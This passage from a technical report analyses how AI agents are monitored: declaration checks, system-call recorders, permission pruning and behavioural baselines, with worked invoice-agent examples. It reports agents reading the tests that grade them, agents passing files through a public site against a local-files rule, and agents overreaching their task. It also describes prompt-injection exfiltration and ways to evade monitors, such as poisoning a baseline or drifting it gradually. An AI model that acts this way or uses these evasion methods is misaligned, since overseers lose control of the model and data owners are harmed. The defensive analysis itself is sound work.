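5  payments.draft(4471, £1,850)
6  mail.send(4471, "Please send your order number.")
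```

The second call looks like a file conversion, but the system-level record splits it into five events. The clerk is authorised to do everything in this trace, so the table omits the authority test.

| Event | Declared? | Part of the task? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice email | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 2a. Start `convert.sh` | No | Yes | Alert |
| 2b. Open `invoice.pdf` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
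| 2c. Run `pdftotext` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 2d. Open the payment service's key file | No | No | Block |
| 2e. Connect to `files.example.net` | No | No | Block |
| 3. Read supplier 4471's record | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 4. Read supplier 4502's record | Yes | No | Alert |
| 5. Draft the payment | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 6. Ask for the order number | No | Yes | Alert |

If the check had used only the gateway's log, it would have produced one alert for call 2, about an undeclared script with a harmless name, and a busy clerk would probably have dismissed the alert.

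The monitor's position determines whether it can block 2d and 2e. The gateway could refuse all of call 2, but it can't allow the conversion while blocking the upload. A log of system calls reveals the upload but may arrive after the key has been sent. To block only those two events, the office needs a sandbox or firewall that refuses them as they happen.

### What AgentSpy records below the tool calls

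AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the agent in a small virtual machine with a full operating system. Linux's audit system records the system calls of the agent and every program it starts, and the network monitor Zeek supplies the names of the hosts they contact. AgentSpy leaves out very frequent calls that identify no file, program or host, such as memory management calls. It starts recording after the environment is ready and stops before it collects the results, which keeps its own preparations out of the record.

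It then reduces each run to counts of commands, files and hosts. To compare runs a and b, it calculates the following for each type of resource and averages the three results:

```
sim(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))
```

Here p_a(r) is the share of resource r among all the resources of its type in run a. Two runs with the same resources in the same proportions score 1, and two with no resources in common score 0. The score doesn't depend on volume, so an agent that contacts the same hosts a hundred times as often, in the same proportions, still scores 1 for hosts.

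For the 77 tasks mentioned earlier, the researchers used three models, all in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of three runs of the same task were more similar than sets that mixed in another task. This was a fairly easy test because the researchers compared each task with the one whose skills differed most from its own.

Their next experiment is closer to the conformance check. They took the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests, and two of them read AgentSpy's reports for activity unrelated to the task. They flagged 16, the 18% mentioned earlier, but the models differed greatly:

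| Model | Combinations that always passed | Flagged for unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 11 (41%) |

The models passed different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough ranking. A combination counted if any of its three runs contained the activity, so the rate for a single run could be lower. In eight of the 16 combinations, the agent contacted a service that the researchers considered irrelevant. In five it explored the environment, and in six, all with DeepSeek, it read the tests that would grade its work. These groups overlap.

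The two readers disagreed on only one combination, but a reader outside the team might disagree with them both. One flagged agent was checking a bibliography for invented citations. Crossref returned only rough matches, so the agent searched the web with DuckDuckGo. The researchers counted this as unrequested network access, although many people would consider it a sensible next step. Readers can't settle such a case from the declaration unless it lists the permitted hosts.

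Bühler and colleagues cite a clearer case, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had to use only local files. A fault stopped them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. No attacker was involved. A monitor that knew about the local-files rule could have caught this from the network record alone.

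The security test of AgentSpy used five attacks in which a skill's instructions direct the agent to run a malicious script. It included five runs of each task with that instruction and five without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. It raised none in the other 32 runs, but with so few runs the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9%.

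AgentSpy missed the same attack all four times. The script added a malicious address to the settings of Git, a version-control program, so that the agent might later send code to it. The change stayed inside the agent's own workspace and caused no network traffic. It broke none of AgentSpy's rules, which forbid reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places, gaining privileges and contacting unlisted hosts. These rules are general prohibitions that the tester can relax for a task, and they don't compare the agent's activity with what the skill declares. Comparing the change with a declaration specific enough to cover Git settings could have exposed it. The researchers suggest a custom rule that flags any new address in a task that has no reason to add one.

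The researchers didn't count how often an agent's trace omitted important activity across their runs, so the rate is unknown. They found no significant slowdown from the recording, but with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

### A declaration that the container enforces

AgentSpy lets an attack finish so that it can record every step. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system from the same group, prevents the action instead. It gives each MCP server a manifest with a short description and a list of capabilities, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`. The capability vocabulary adapts Android's permissions to desktop computers.

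Few servers have a manifest, so a language model writes one from the code. An agent running GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five versions of the manifest, giving a reason for each capability. GPT-5 then merges the drafts, and the software rejects any capability that isn't in the vocabulary. The group did this for 296 popular servers and spent about $99 generating two sets of manifests, one of which used Android's own permission list.

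The enforcement works in stages:

1. The server starts in a container with no privileges.
2. The user turns each general capability into a specific permission, such as read access to one folder or a connection to one web address. If the agent asks for something outside the manifest, the system stops it.
3. The container receives only the approved folders and environment variables, and its firewall opens only the addresses of approved hosts.

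This adds less than half a second when a server starts and under a millisecond to a typical operation. However, the container downloads and installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so the rules would not restrict any code that runs during installation.

Two of the researchers checked the generated manifests by writing their own for 48 servers and comparing the two sets. Each manifest marks 17 capabilities as "needed" or "not needed", and 787 of the 816 entries (96.4%) matched. This percentage overstates how accurate the generated manifests are, because most servers need only a few capabilities and most entries are therefore "not needed".

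The paper doesn't report how many of the 816 were needed, but its other figures allow an estimate. Across all 296 generated manifests, network access appears in 83.1%, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%. Together these make 2.86 capabilities per server, or about 137 for 48 servers. The researchers also report 23 capabilities that the generator missed and six that it added wrongly. If the 48 servers resemble the rest, and ignoring the rarer capabilities, the entries divide roughly like this:

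| | Needed, according to the researchers | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator listed it | 131 | 6 |
| Generator left it out | 23 | 656 |

An empty manifest for every server would match 662 of the 816 entries, or 81%. The generator does much better, but it finds only about 131 of the 154 needed capabilities, a recall of 85%. The paper reports a recall of 0.96, which doesn't fit its counts. With 23 misses, a recall of 0.96 would require about 575 needed entries, not 154, which is 12 of the 17 capabilities for the average server.

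Users would care more about how many manifests are entirely correct, which was 28 of 48. Most of the errors are omissions. When a manifest is enforced, an omission makes the server fail, so it tends to get corrected, as with the Android apps discussed earlier.

The group also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. The paper reports that 80.9% were correct, but this is 17 of only 21 definite verdicts, because 71 developers never replied and four cases were still under discussion. With so few verdicts, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. No developer pointed out a missing capability, so the paper gives a recall of 100%. But the researchers' own reading had found 23 missing capabilities among 48 of the same servers, so the developers' silence is probably weak evidence that the manifests were complete.

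In the attack tests, the container blocked servers that read private keys or contacted a hidden host. It couldn't stop a server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through another tool to a permitted endpoint.

The researchers generated the manifests for two of the blocked servers from the original, harmless versions. If the generator had read the malicious code, it might have listed the attacker's access as a requirement, and the container would have allowed it. Generating a manifest from code makes the declared set a copy of the inferred set. Such a manifest can limit what later versions do, but it's a poor way to detect hidden behaviour in the version under review.

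*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole agents, using behaviour certificates that list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Either the developer issues the certificate, or the organisation that deploys the agent signs its own after an inspection. Software around the agent then enforces it. In the paper's example, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account, and a certificate that limits the assistant to reading would prevent it from scheduling the payment. The invoice agent in this report has to draft payments, so its certificate would have to permit that call whatever account number it contained. For this problem, the paper suggests a separate policy that requires a person to confirm bank details. The paper reports no experiments, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written certificate can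 create a false sense of security.

### Many agents on one cluster

Attribution is especially difficult on scientific computing clusters because agents run alongside other people's jobs and share storage with them. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a monitor designed for this setting. Each agent has a profile that specifies which folders, hosts and tools it may use, how much data it may move and whether it may exchange data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task.

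AEGIS ties the profile to the job number that the cluster's scheduler assigns. The agent still acts under its user's identity, but the monitor can compare the agent's activity with the limits for that job rather than with everything the user is allowed to do.

AEGIS uses a small program in the operating system's kernel to monitor six kinds of system call, and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. It slows a job down for a minor violation, removes its access to shared files for a moderate one, suspends it for a severe one, and ends it and revokes the credentials for a critical one. The verifier also compares activity across jobs, so if one agent writes to a path and another soon reads from it, AEGIS raises an alert about a possible hidden channel. A monitor that checks each agent separately would miss this.

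Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS caught all 12, typically after half a second, because the attacks started in the middle of the one-second interval. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had typically left the cluster, a small amount of data that could still easily include an API key.

The harmless workload consisted of 42 actions in six simulated workflows and produced no alerts. This result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 7% even if the actions were independent, which they weren't.

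In a separate simulation, the researchers removed four specialised checks one at a time, and each removal let one of the four attacks through. A profile with only path limits caught none of them. The checks therefore work as designed, but because each one matches a single attack, it is hard to predict how AEGIS would handle an attack its designers hadn't planned for. One of the four checks, a list of known injection phrases, is off by default.

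### Cutting permissions that nobody uses

An administrator can also use logs to reduce an agent's access, by looking for permissions that never appear in them (the set G − O) rather than for actions outside the declaration.

Cloud providers automate this comparison. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that reads the CloudTrail log and writes a policy template with the permissions that a user or role used. The administrator chooses the period, up to 90 days, and can replace a broad policy with the generated one. Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence* describes a tool that recommends revoking a role if nobody has used its permissions for 90 days, or suggests a narrower role if only some have gone unused. Google Cloud uses machine learning to predict which permissions a user will need.

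Suppose suppliers send the invoice agent a statement on the last day of each quarter, and the statements are too large for mail. The agent needs `files.read` on 31 March and again on 30 June, 91 days later. On 29 June, an administrator generates a policy from the previous 90 days, 1 April to 29 June. The agent didn't use `files.read` in that period, so the new policy leaves it out, and the agent fails the next morning.

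The administrator was unlucky with the date. If a task recurs every T days and the log covers W days, a policy generated on a random day misses the task with probability

```
1 − W/T     (for W < T)
```

The chance of missing a quarterly task is about 1% with a 90-day log and 67% with a 30-day log. For a yearly task, it is 75% even with a 90-day log. Daily checks make the quarterly case much worse, because a strict 90-day rule would then remove `files.read` just before the end of every quarter except the one from 31 December to 31 March, when the gap is 90 days. Google's tool only makes recommendations, so a person who knew about the statements could still object.

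According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, Google protects privacy by removing usage patterns that are too rare across its cloud before it trains the shared model. The training data may therefore not include an unusual quarterly job.

AgentWarden tries to learn the right tools for each kind of task. Sidik and Rokach measure excess access by the number of tools an agent uses divided by the number it can see. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, the average was 0.053 over 500 generated tasks with 17 tools available. That is slightly less than one tool per task, so these were very simple tasks. AgentWarden sorts sessions into six types and uses reinforcement learning on its log to choose which tools the agent sees for each type. The reward is

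```
R = U − 0.3 × (1 − ratio) − 5 × P
```

U is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and P is the number of calls that the gateway blocked.

This reward works against rare tasks. Say the invoice agent uses three tools in an ordinary session and needs `files.read` as a fourth only at the end of the quarter. Keeping the fourth tool visible lowers the ratio to 3/4 in every ordinary session, which costs 0.075. Removing it makes the quarterly session fail, which costs 1. The tool is therefore worth keeping only if the share f of sessions that need it satisfies

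```
f × 1 > (1 − f) × 0.075,   so f > 7%
```

With one session per working day, the quarterly task makes up about 1.5% of sessions. A policy that learned this reward perfectly would remove the tool, and the task would fail every quarter unless AgentWarden happened to give the quarterly session its own type.

The actual policy did worse than that. In production testing, both trained versions ended up offering only a memory search for every type of task. AgentWarden now detects this and falls back on handwritten rules. Sidik and Rokach report a ratio of 0.557 in 20 live sessions, but because the trained versions offered the same tool for every task type, it isn't clear how much of that came from learning. In a separate comparison on 100 tasks, the handwritten rules alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

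Removing unused tools also did little against injected instructions. In this version of AgentDojo, a standard test, the success rate of 949 such attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Presumably most of the attacks could use tools that the task needed anyway.

An administrator can avoid the quarterly failure by checking the code before revoking anything, as in the earlier example, or by letting the agent request a dormant permission when it needs it. Somebody then has to answer a prompt once a quarter, which seems acceptable. The logs need checking too, because a policy generated from them permits whatever the agent did during the logged period. If an attacker used the agent to send mail in April, the policy generated in June will include `mail.send`.

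## How is a baseline of normal agent behaviour built?

A baseline describes how an agent normally behaves, based on its own earlier runs or on similar agents. To build one, a security team collects runs it trusts, reduces them to features such as the tools used and their order, and fits a model that scores how unusual a new run is. In published tests, the best baselines caught about 90% to 97% of staged attacks and other anomalies and wrongly flagged about 3% to 10% of harmless runs. However, most of the tested agents behaved in regular ways, and every test used a baseline fitted to runs that the researchers knew or assumed were clean.

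Comparing an agent's calls with its declaration can't detect misuse that uses only declared capabilities. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent has now declared `mail.send` and `files.read`, so the declaration covers all five APIs. A hidden instruction in an email then causes the agent to read three files from shared storage and send them to an outside address. Every call is declared and permitted, so O − D is empty. A monitor could still check whether the calls fit the task, but it would need a baseline of what the task normally involves.

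### Two earlier kinds of baseline

The idea of learning a program's normal behaviour is much older than AI agents. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed it for Unix programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded the system calls of programs such as sendmail, which delivers mail, and moved a short window along each record to list which calls followed which, ignoring the calls' arguments. When an intruder exploited a program, the program made calls in combinations missing from the list, and the share of mismatches rose.

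*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014), by Alessandra Gorla and colleagues, introduced CHABADA, which compares an app with its peers instead of its past. The researchers grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics of their store descriptions, then looked for unusual uses of sensitive APIs within each group. Sending text messages, for example, is unusual for a weather app but not for a messaging app. CHABADA flagged 56% of a set of malicious apps without any prior examples of malware. It inspected the apps' code, so in the notation used earlier it compared inferred capabilities rather than observed behaviour.

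An agent's own history gives a more exact baseline than the behaviour of similar agents does, but a new agent has no history. A peer baseline is available from the first day and can reveal an agent that has misbehaved since it was installed. However, it requires many similar agents, and any misbehaviour they all share will look normal.

### From logs to a threshold

A team first has to decide what the baseline covers, which could be an agent, a type of task or a user. A baseline that mixes different kinds of work hides what is unusual for each. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), for instance, learns separate rules for the same file-reading tool in a research assistant and in an IT support agent, because only the IT support agent normally reads system settings. But dividing the runs more finely leaves fewer for each baseline.

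The team then collects runs it has reason to trust, for example by running the agent in a controlled trial or by keeping only runs whose results somebody has checked. Next it chooses features. The habits shown for the invoice agent in the table are invented.

| Feature | Normal for the invoice agent | Misuse it could reveal | Harmless event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Rarely uses `files.read` | Search of shared storage | Several oversized attachments |
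| Order | Looks up the supplier before drafting a payment | Payment drafted without a lookup | New workflow from the developer |
| Arguments | Drafts payments of £50 to £9,000 | Payment of £90,000 | Large annual order |
| Data volume | Opens one or two attachments per run | Forty files in one run | Backlog after a holiday |
| Destinations | Writes to known suppliers | Mail to an attacker | First invoice from a new supplier |

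The baseline can be as simple as a list of everything the agent has done before. It can also be a set of permitted ranges, a measure of distance from the average run, or a trained classifier.

Finally, the team sets a threshold for raising an alert, using harmless runs that it kept out of the learning set. Suppose it picks the highest score among n such runs. If the next harmless run comes from the same source, the chance that it scores higher is at most

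```
1 / (n + 1)
```

A team that wants this rule to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1% needs at least 99 held-out runs. It then has to decide when to renew the baseline, because both the agent and its work will change.

### Five normal runs and a new one

Here are five normal runs of the invoice agent:

1. `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft`
2. `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft`
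3. `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` → `mail.send` (the order number is missing)
4. `mail.read` → `files.read` → `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft` (the attachment is oversized)
5. `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft` → `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft` (two invoices)

The runs contain 14 pairs of consecutive calls, but only six different ones:

| Pair | Runs containing it |
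|---|---|
| `mail.read` → `suppliers.read` | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| `suppliers.read` → `payments.draft` | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| `suppliers.read` → `mail.send` | 3 |
| `mail.read` → `files.read` | 4 |
| `files.read` → `suppliers.read` | 4 |
| `payments.draft` → `mail.read` | 5 |

Now the agent obeys the hidden instruction and steals three files:

`mail.read` → `files.read` → `files.read` → `files.read` → `mail.send`

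The new run has four pairs. The first is on the list, but the two `files.read` → `files.read` pairs and the final `files.read` → `mail.send` pair are not, so the run's score is 3/4, or 0.75.

The five normal runs all score 0, but only because the list came from them, so comparing the theft with them is unfair. A fairer test is to remove each run in turn, rebuild the list from the other four and score the removed run. Runs 1 and 2 still score 0, but run 5 scores 0.2, run 3 scores 0.5 and run 4 scores 0.67. The threshold therefore has to be at least 0.67 to avoid flagging normal work. The theft only just exceeds that, so five runs are too few for a reliable baseline.

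More runs would help cover more harmless variation, but some misuse would still score 0 because the pairs, like Forrest's windows, don't include the calls' arguments. For example, an agent that reads an email, looks up a supplier and sends that supplier's prices to a competitor calls the same tools in the same order as in run 3.

### When the order of calls varies

A list of pairs also flags a harmless change of order as new behaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to separate order that matters from order that doesn't, and tests it on two simulated agents. The method needs only the tool calls and results that a gateway records.

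One of the agents directs patients to clinic departments. It always looks up the symptoms before it consults a department, but it can consult several departments in any order. TraceAegis infers these patterns from past runs and assigns each tool a level. Tools that other tools depend on go higher, and interchangeable tools share a level. TraceAegis then splits each run into units that go down through the levels. A run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress is split into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry, whichever department the agent consults first.

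A language model then turns the units into rules about content. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain led there in another, the combined rule accepts both symptoms. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or if a familiar unit breaks its rule, such as foot pain leading to an ear, nose and throat clinic. For the invoice agent, a similar rule could require that when an order number is missing, the agent emails the supplier on that invoice. Unlike the list of pairs, this rule would catch an email to a competitor.

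For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the rest had familiar sequences with the wrong content. Judging from the published scores, the test used 300 of the harmless runs, which presumably left 1,000 for learning. Each cell below gives the share of abnormal runs caught, then the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless runs flagged and is calculated from those scores.

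| Model used by TraceAegis | Clinic agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96%, 3% | 93%, 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97%, 8% | 93%, 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97%, 9% | 93%, 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94%, 16% | 86%, 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93%, 36% | 71%, 22% |

The choice of model evidently matters a lot, mostly for false alarms. Splitting into units also matters a lot. Without that step, the rules mixed several kinds of medical visit together, and the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of abnormal runs caught) fell to 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.76 for DeepSeek-V3 on what appears to be the clinic agent. This badly built baseline was worse than none, since the same models scored 0.87 and 0.85 there without TraceAegis.

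Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent, where it detected 132 of 140 staged changes to the sequence of calls. In one, a payload hidden in a public repository made the agent write its report before verifying the result. The researchers don't report how many of the company's harmless runs TraceAegis flagged. Both agents follow a fixed workflow that the researchers designed, which makes their normal behaviour unusually easy to learn. A coding agent's runs would probably vary far more.

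### Learning which arguments are normal

AgentGuardian focuses on the values that a tool receives. During a trial period, it records the agent's calls and builds a graph of permitted sequences. It also converts each call's text and measurements into 150 numbers to group similar calls. It then derives from each group a range for every measurement, such as running time or hour of day, and a text pattern that new arguments must match.

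This is one of the learned patterns, for the files that a research agent may read:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The first accepts text files in the `Cars` folder, and the second accepts certain files in the `AI` folder. The third accepts any path without spaces, so `./HR/salaries.txt` would pass, as would a path that leads out of the working folder. The pattern therefore doesn't limit the agent to the `Cars` and `AI` folders, although Abaev and colleagues say it does. Because the rules are readable, a person could review the learned policy and correct this.

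The same policy's time limits, by contrast, are too narrow. It allows file reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the logs. A researcher who worked until 20:30 would trigger a violation.

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each application, AgentGuardian learned from 60 normal runs, and they then tested it on 40 other normal runs and ten misleading requests. It caught 18 of the 20 misleading requests and rejected eight of the 80 normal runs. With only 20 misleading requests, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

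AgentGuardian also stopped six normal requests because the agent's model had invented a file name or chosen an irrelevant tool. The researchers count these separately from false rejections, which is reasonable because the agent had made a mistake. But a user would still have seen 14 of 80 normal requests (17.5%) stopped.

Some of the misleading requests were also easy to spot. The published examples for the research assistant include malformed email addresses such as `gracewilson@@mail`, which ordinary input validation would reject. The examples for the IT agent are closer to real attacks, such as a complaint about a slow computer followed by an instruction to list all the users on the network. Both of AgentGuardian's misses were in the IT application.

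### Learning where arguments come from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that records whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted record or outside content such as an email. It records the source because a thief's account number can look normal. The agent reports the source itself, so the program also searches the outside content for the value, in case a hijacked agent claims that an attacker's account number came from the user.

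It then decides whether to allow each action in up to three steps:

1. A classifier examines 17 features of the run, including the preceding tools and the sources of the arguments. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on.
2. A list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier harmless runs settles some of the remaining cases. By the paper's formula, a value passes if it is on the list or if Agent-Sentry can trace it to a trusted source.
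3. A language model compares whatever is left with the user's request and a short extract from the outside content.

Suppose a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay an attached invoice from a new supplier. The classifier may be unable to decide because the account number comes from an email, and the number isn't on the list. The language model then checks whether the number appears in the ordinary text of the invoice or in an added instruction like "use this account instead". It would probably catch the added instruction, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it won't reliably catch a forged invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

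The researchers built a dataset of 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks across seven agents, in areas such as banking, travel and shopping. They tested two versions of the first step, one using a machine-learning classifier and the other using combinations of 11 handwritten tests.

| | Machine-learning classifier | Handwritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Harmless runs allowed | 96.4% | 89.3% |
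| Actions settled in the first step | 96.1% | 54.0% |
| Actions sent to the language model | 3.1% | 31.0% |

Performance was worst for the GitHub and shopping agents, which often have a legitimate reason to use values from outside content. On a smaller set based on hand-written tasks from two existing benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

Agent-Sentry isn't purely a baseline, because both versions of the first step learn from labelled attacks as well as normal runs. The attacks reuse at most 63 injected goals, paired with different user requests, and the smaller set draws on the same goals, so the results are better evidence about familiar attacks in new settings than about new kinds of attack. The handwritten version also allows an action by default if none of its learned combinations matches, whereas a baseline should not allow unfamiliar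 behaviour by default.

### Does it do better than counting steps?

A complicated monitor can score well because abnormal runs happen to be longer or shorter than normal ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, test for this by comparing monitors with simple rules that ignore a run's content. (They call these rules "structural baselines", so in their title the word means a score to beat rather than a description of normal behaviour.)

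They study agents that fail without any error message, usually by giving up, rather than agents under attack. Their own monitor learns from successful runs only. It reads the activations, which are the numbers inside the agent's model, just before each action. For step t, it calculates

```
z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d
```

Here h_t contains the d activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in the successful runs. A run's score is its highest z_t, so one strange step is enough to give the whole run a high score. The monitor flags a run if it scores higher than 90% of the trusted runs.

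The main test used 660 runs of a customer-service agent for an airline and a shop, and 64 of the runs succeeded. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance between activations and those in successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
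| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Share of unseen tool transitions, plus repeated calls | 0.619 |
| Distance between the text and that of successful runs | 0.551 |

The fourth method is nearly the same as the scoring of the invoice agent above, and it did worse than counting steps. This isn't strong evidence against using it to detect attacks, because an agent that gives up early may never make an unusual transition, whereas a hijacked agent usually has to do something extra.

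In the TraceAegis tests, the clinic agent's harmless runs averaged 4.67 calls, while the two kinds of abnormal run averaged 3.41 and 6.63. A simple rule based on the number of calls might have caught some of the abnormal runs. Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis only with language models, so we don't know how well such a rule would have worked.

Most companies couldn't copy the activation method exactly, because they use models through an API that doesn't expose activations. Even where the method works, most of its alerts would be false alarms if failures were rare.

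### Misuse in the learning period

Any attack during the learning period becomes part of the baseline and counts as normal, as it would in a policy generated from logs. Adding the invoice agent's theft to the five normal runs would put `files.read` → `files.read` and `files.read` → `mail.send` on the list. The next identical theft would score 0 instead of 0.75.

Abaev and colleagues assume that the trial period contains no misuse, but suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Rarity is a poor sign of misuse in a small sample. Keeping only the pairs that appear in at least two of the invoice agent's six runs would remove the two pairs that the theft added, but also three of the six legitimate pairs, including the one for writing to a supplier about a missing order number. An attacker could also get past this rule by repeating the theft.

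Some designs make such a mistake hard to undo. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones, so a relationship learned from an attack stays until someone rebuilds the baseline. Agent-Sentry's list has a similar weakness. If a fraudulent payment got into the learning runs, the second step would accept the same account number whenever the first step couldn't decide.

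Baselines that use averages may be more robust than lists. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the trusted set until they made up 30% of it. The AUROC of the activation method barely changed (0.842 to 0.849), while that of the text method fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that most steps in a failed run are normal, so adding failed runs hardly affects an average over steps. The text method averages over whole runs, and each failed run includes the agent's words on giving up.

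This is less reassuring than it seems, because AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks runs, not whether its threshold is well placed. Suppose that 30% of the trusted runs are really failures and that they all score higher than the successes. If the threshold is set to flag the top 10% of trusted runs, only a third of those failures will exceed it. The monitor would then miss about two thirds of similar failures, even though it would still rank runs almost perfectly.

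The learning runs can also contain mistakes without an attacker. When Abaev and colleagues switched their agents from GPT-4.1 to the smaller GPT-4o mini, the model caused more normal requests to go wrong, rising from 4 to 24 for the research assistant and from 2 to 13 for the IT agent. They found that such planning errors entered the recorded runs and led to worse policies.

A team can reduce these risks by running the conformance check on the learning runs first, and by doing those runs in a test environment with no outside email or web pages. Comparison with similar agents, as in CHABADA, could also expose a habit that an agent has had from the start.

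### Refreshing too seldom or too readily

A baseline may become inaccurate when the agent changes. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by changing an airline agent's sampling temperature, which controls how random its model's choices are. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent. For the changed agent, it was 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one built from the changed agent's own successful runs.

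The effect is small and may not be real. The 0.818 appears to come from scoring successful runs against a reference that included those same runs. In the larger set that contains these runs, doing this raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842. If the figure for the renewed reference has the same flaw, renewing the reference may not have helped. A different temperature is also a mild change compared with a new model or tool. The researchers conclude that a reference is no longer valid once the agent changes, which is plausible but goes well beyond what this experiment shows.

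An outdated threshold is probably the bigger problem in practice. If an update raises every run's score slightly, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless runs will cross the old threshold. Naagarajan and Streif don't report how often this happened.

Refreshing too readily lets an attacker move the baseline gradually. Say a monitor allows the invoice agent to send up to 20% more mail than in the previous week, and recalculates the limit every Monday. An attacker who starts at ten messages a week and always stays within the limit can exceed a thousand in the 27th week, after 26 increases, without an alert:

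```
10 × 1.2^26 ≈ 1,145
```

Keeping a copy of the original baseline would prevent this. The monitor could compare each week with both the recent baseline and the original, and alert someone if the agent had drifted far from the original, even if no single week looked unusual. The team would replace the original only after a deliberate change, such as a new model, and would build the new baseline from reviewed runs. The team would also have to include rare but legitimate work, such as the quarterly statements, in those runs. Reviewers would have more work, and the monitor would probably send more alerts while the business grows.

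### How well do companies think they do this?

Security teams report very different levels of success in defining normal agent behaviour. Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural detection software, surveyed security professionals for a 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective.

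The respondents were rating their own organisations, and nobody tested their baselines. Abnormal AI also benefits if companies conclude that they need better monitoring. According to Help Net Security, 43% of respondents expected AI agents to be their organisation's largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share for the second most popular answer.

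The split may arise because only about half of the respondents said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents at all, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. An organisation without a baseline would naturally describe itself as "not at all effective", so the survey may reflect how many companies have tried to build one more than how well the existing ones work.

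## Does a deviation mean compromise, misuse or a harmless change?

A deviation alone rarely shows its cause. The agent may have been compromised by an instruction planted in something it read, or by a malicious or altered tool. An authorised user may have deliberately misused it, or somebody may have legitimately changed its task, model or software. The agent may also have gone too far in pursuit of its task. Such overreach is not compromise, misuse or a harmless change, because nobody attacked the agent and nobody approved what it did. It seems to be the main cause of the best-documented incidents of 2026.

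### One email with five explanations

Suppose the invoice agent has written only to known suppliers for months. One morning, the gateway logs this:

```
1  mail.read(invoice from supplier 4471)
2  suppliers.read(4471)
3  payments.draft(4471, £1,850)
4  mail.send(accounts@northgate.example, copy of the invoice)
```

The agent has never written to the Northgate address before. Its declaration now includes `mail.send`, so a check of API names finds nothing wrong, but a baseline of destinations raises an alert. At least five explanations fit the log:

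- Planted instruction: the invoice contained a line telling the reader to send a copy to Northgate, and the model obeyed it.
- Altered tool: the server behind `suppliers.read` changed overnight, and its results now include a request to copy invoices to Northgate.
- Misuse: a clerk asked the agent to send the invoice to a friend at Northgate, which competes with supplier 4471.
- Overreach: a clerk asked the agent to get the invoice settled that day. The email's signature mentioned Northgate as the supplier's parent company, and the model decided that writing to it would speed things up.
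- Legitimate change: Northgate is the office's new accountant, and the administrator has changed the agent's instructions so that Northgate gets a copy of every invoice.

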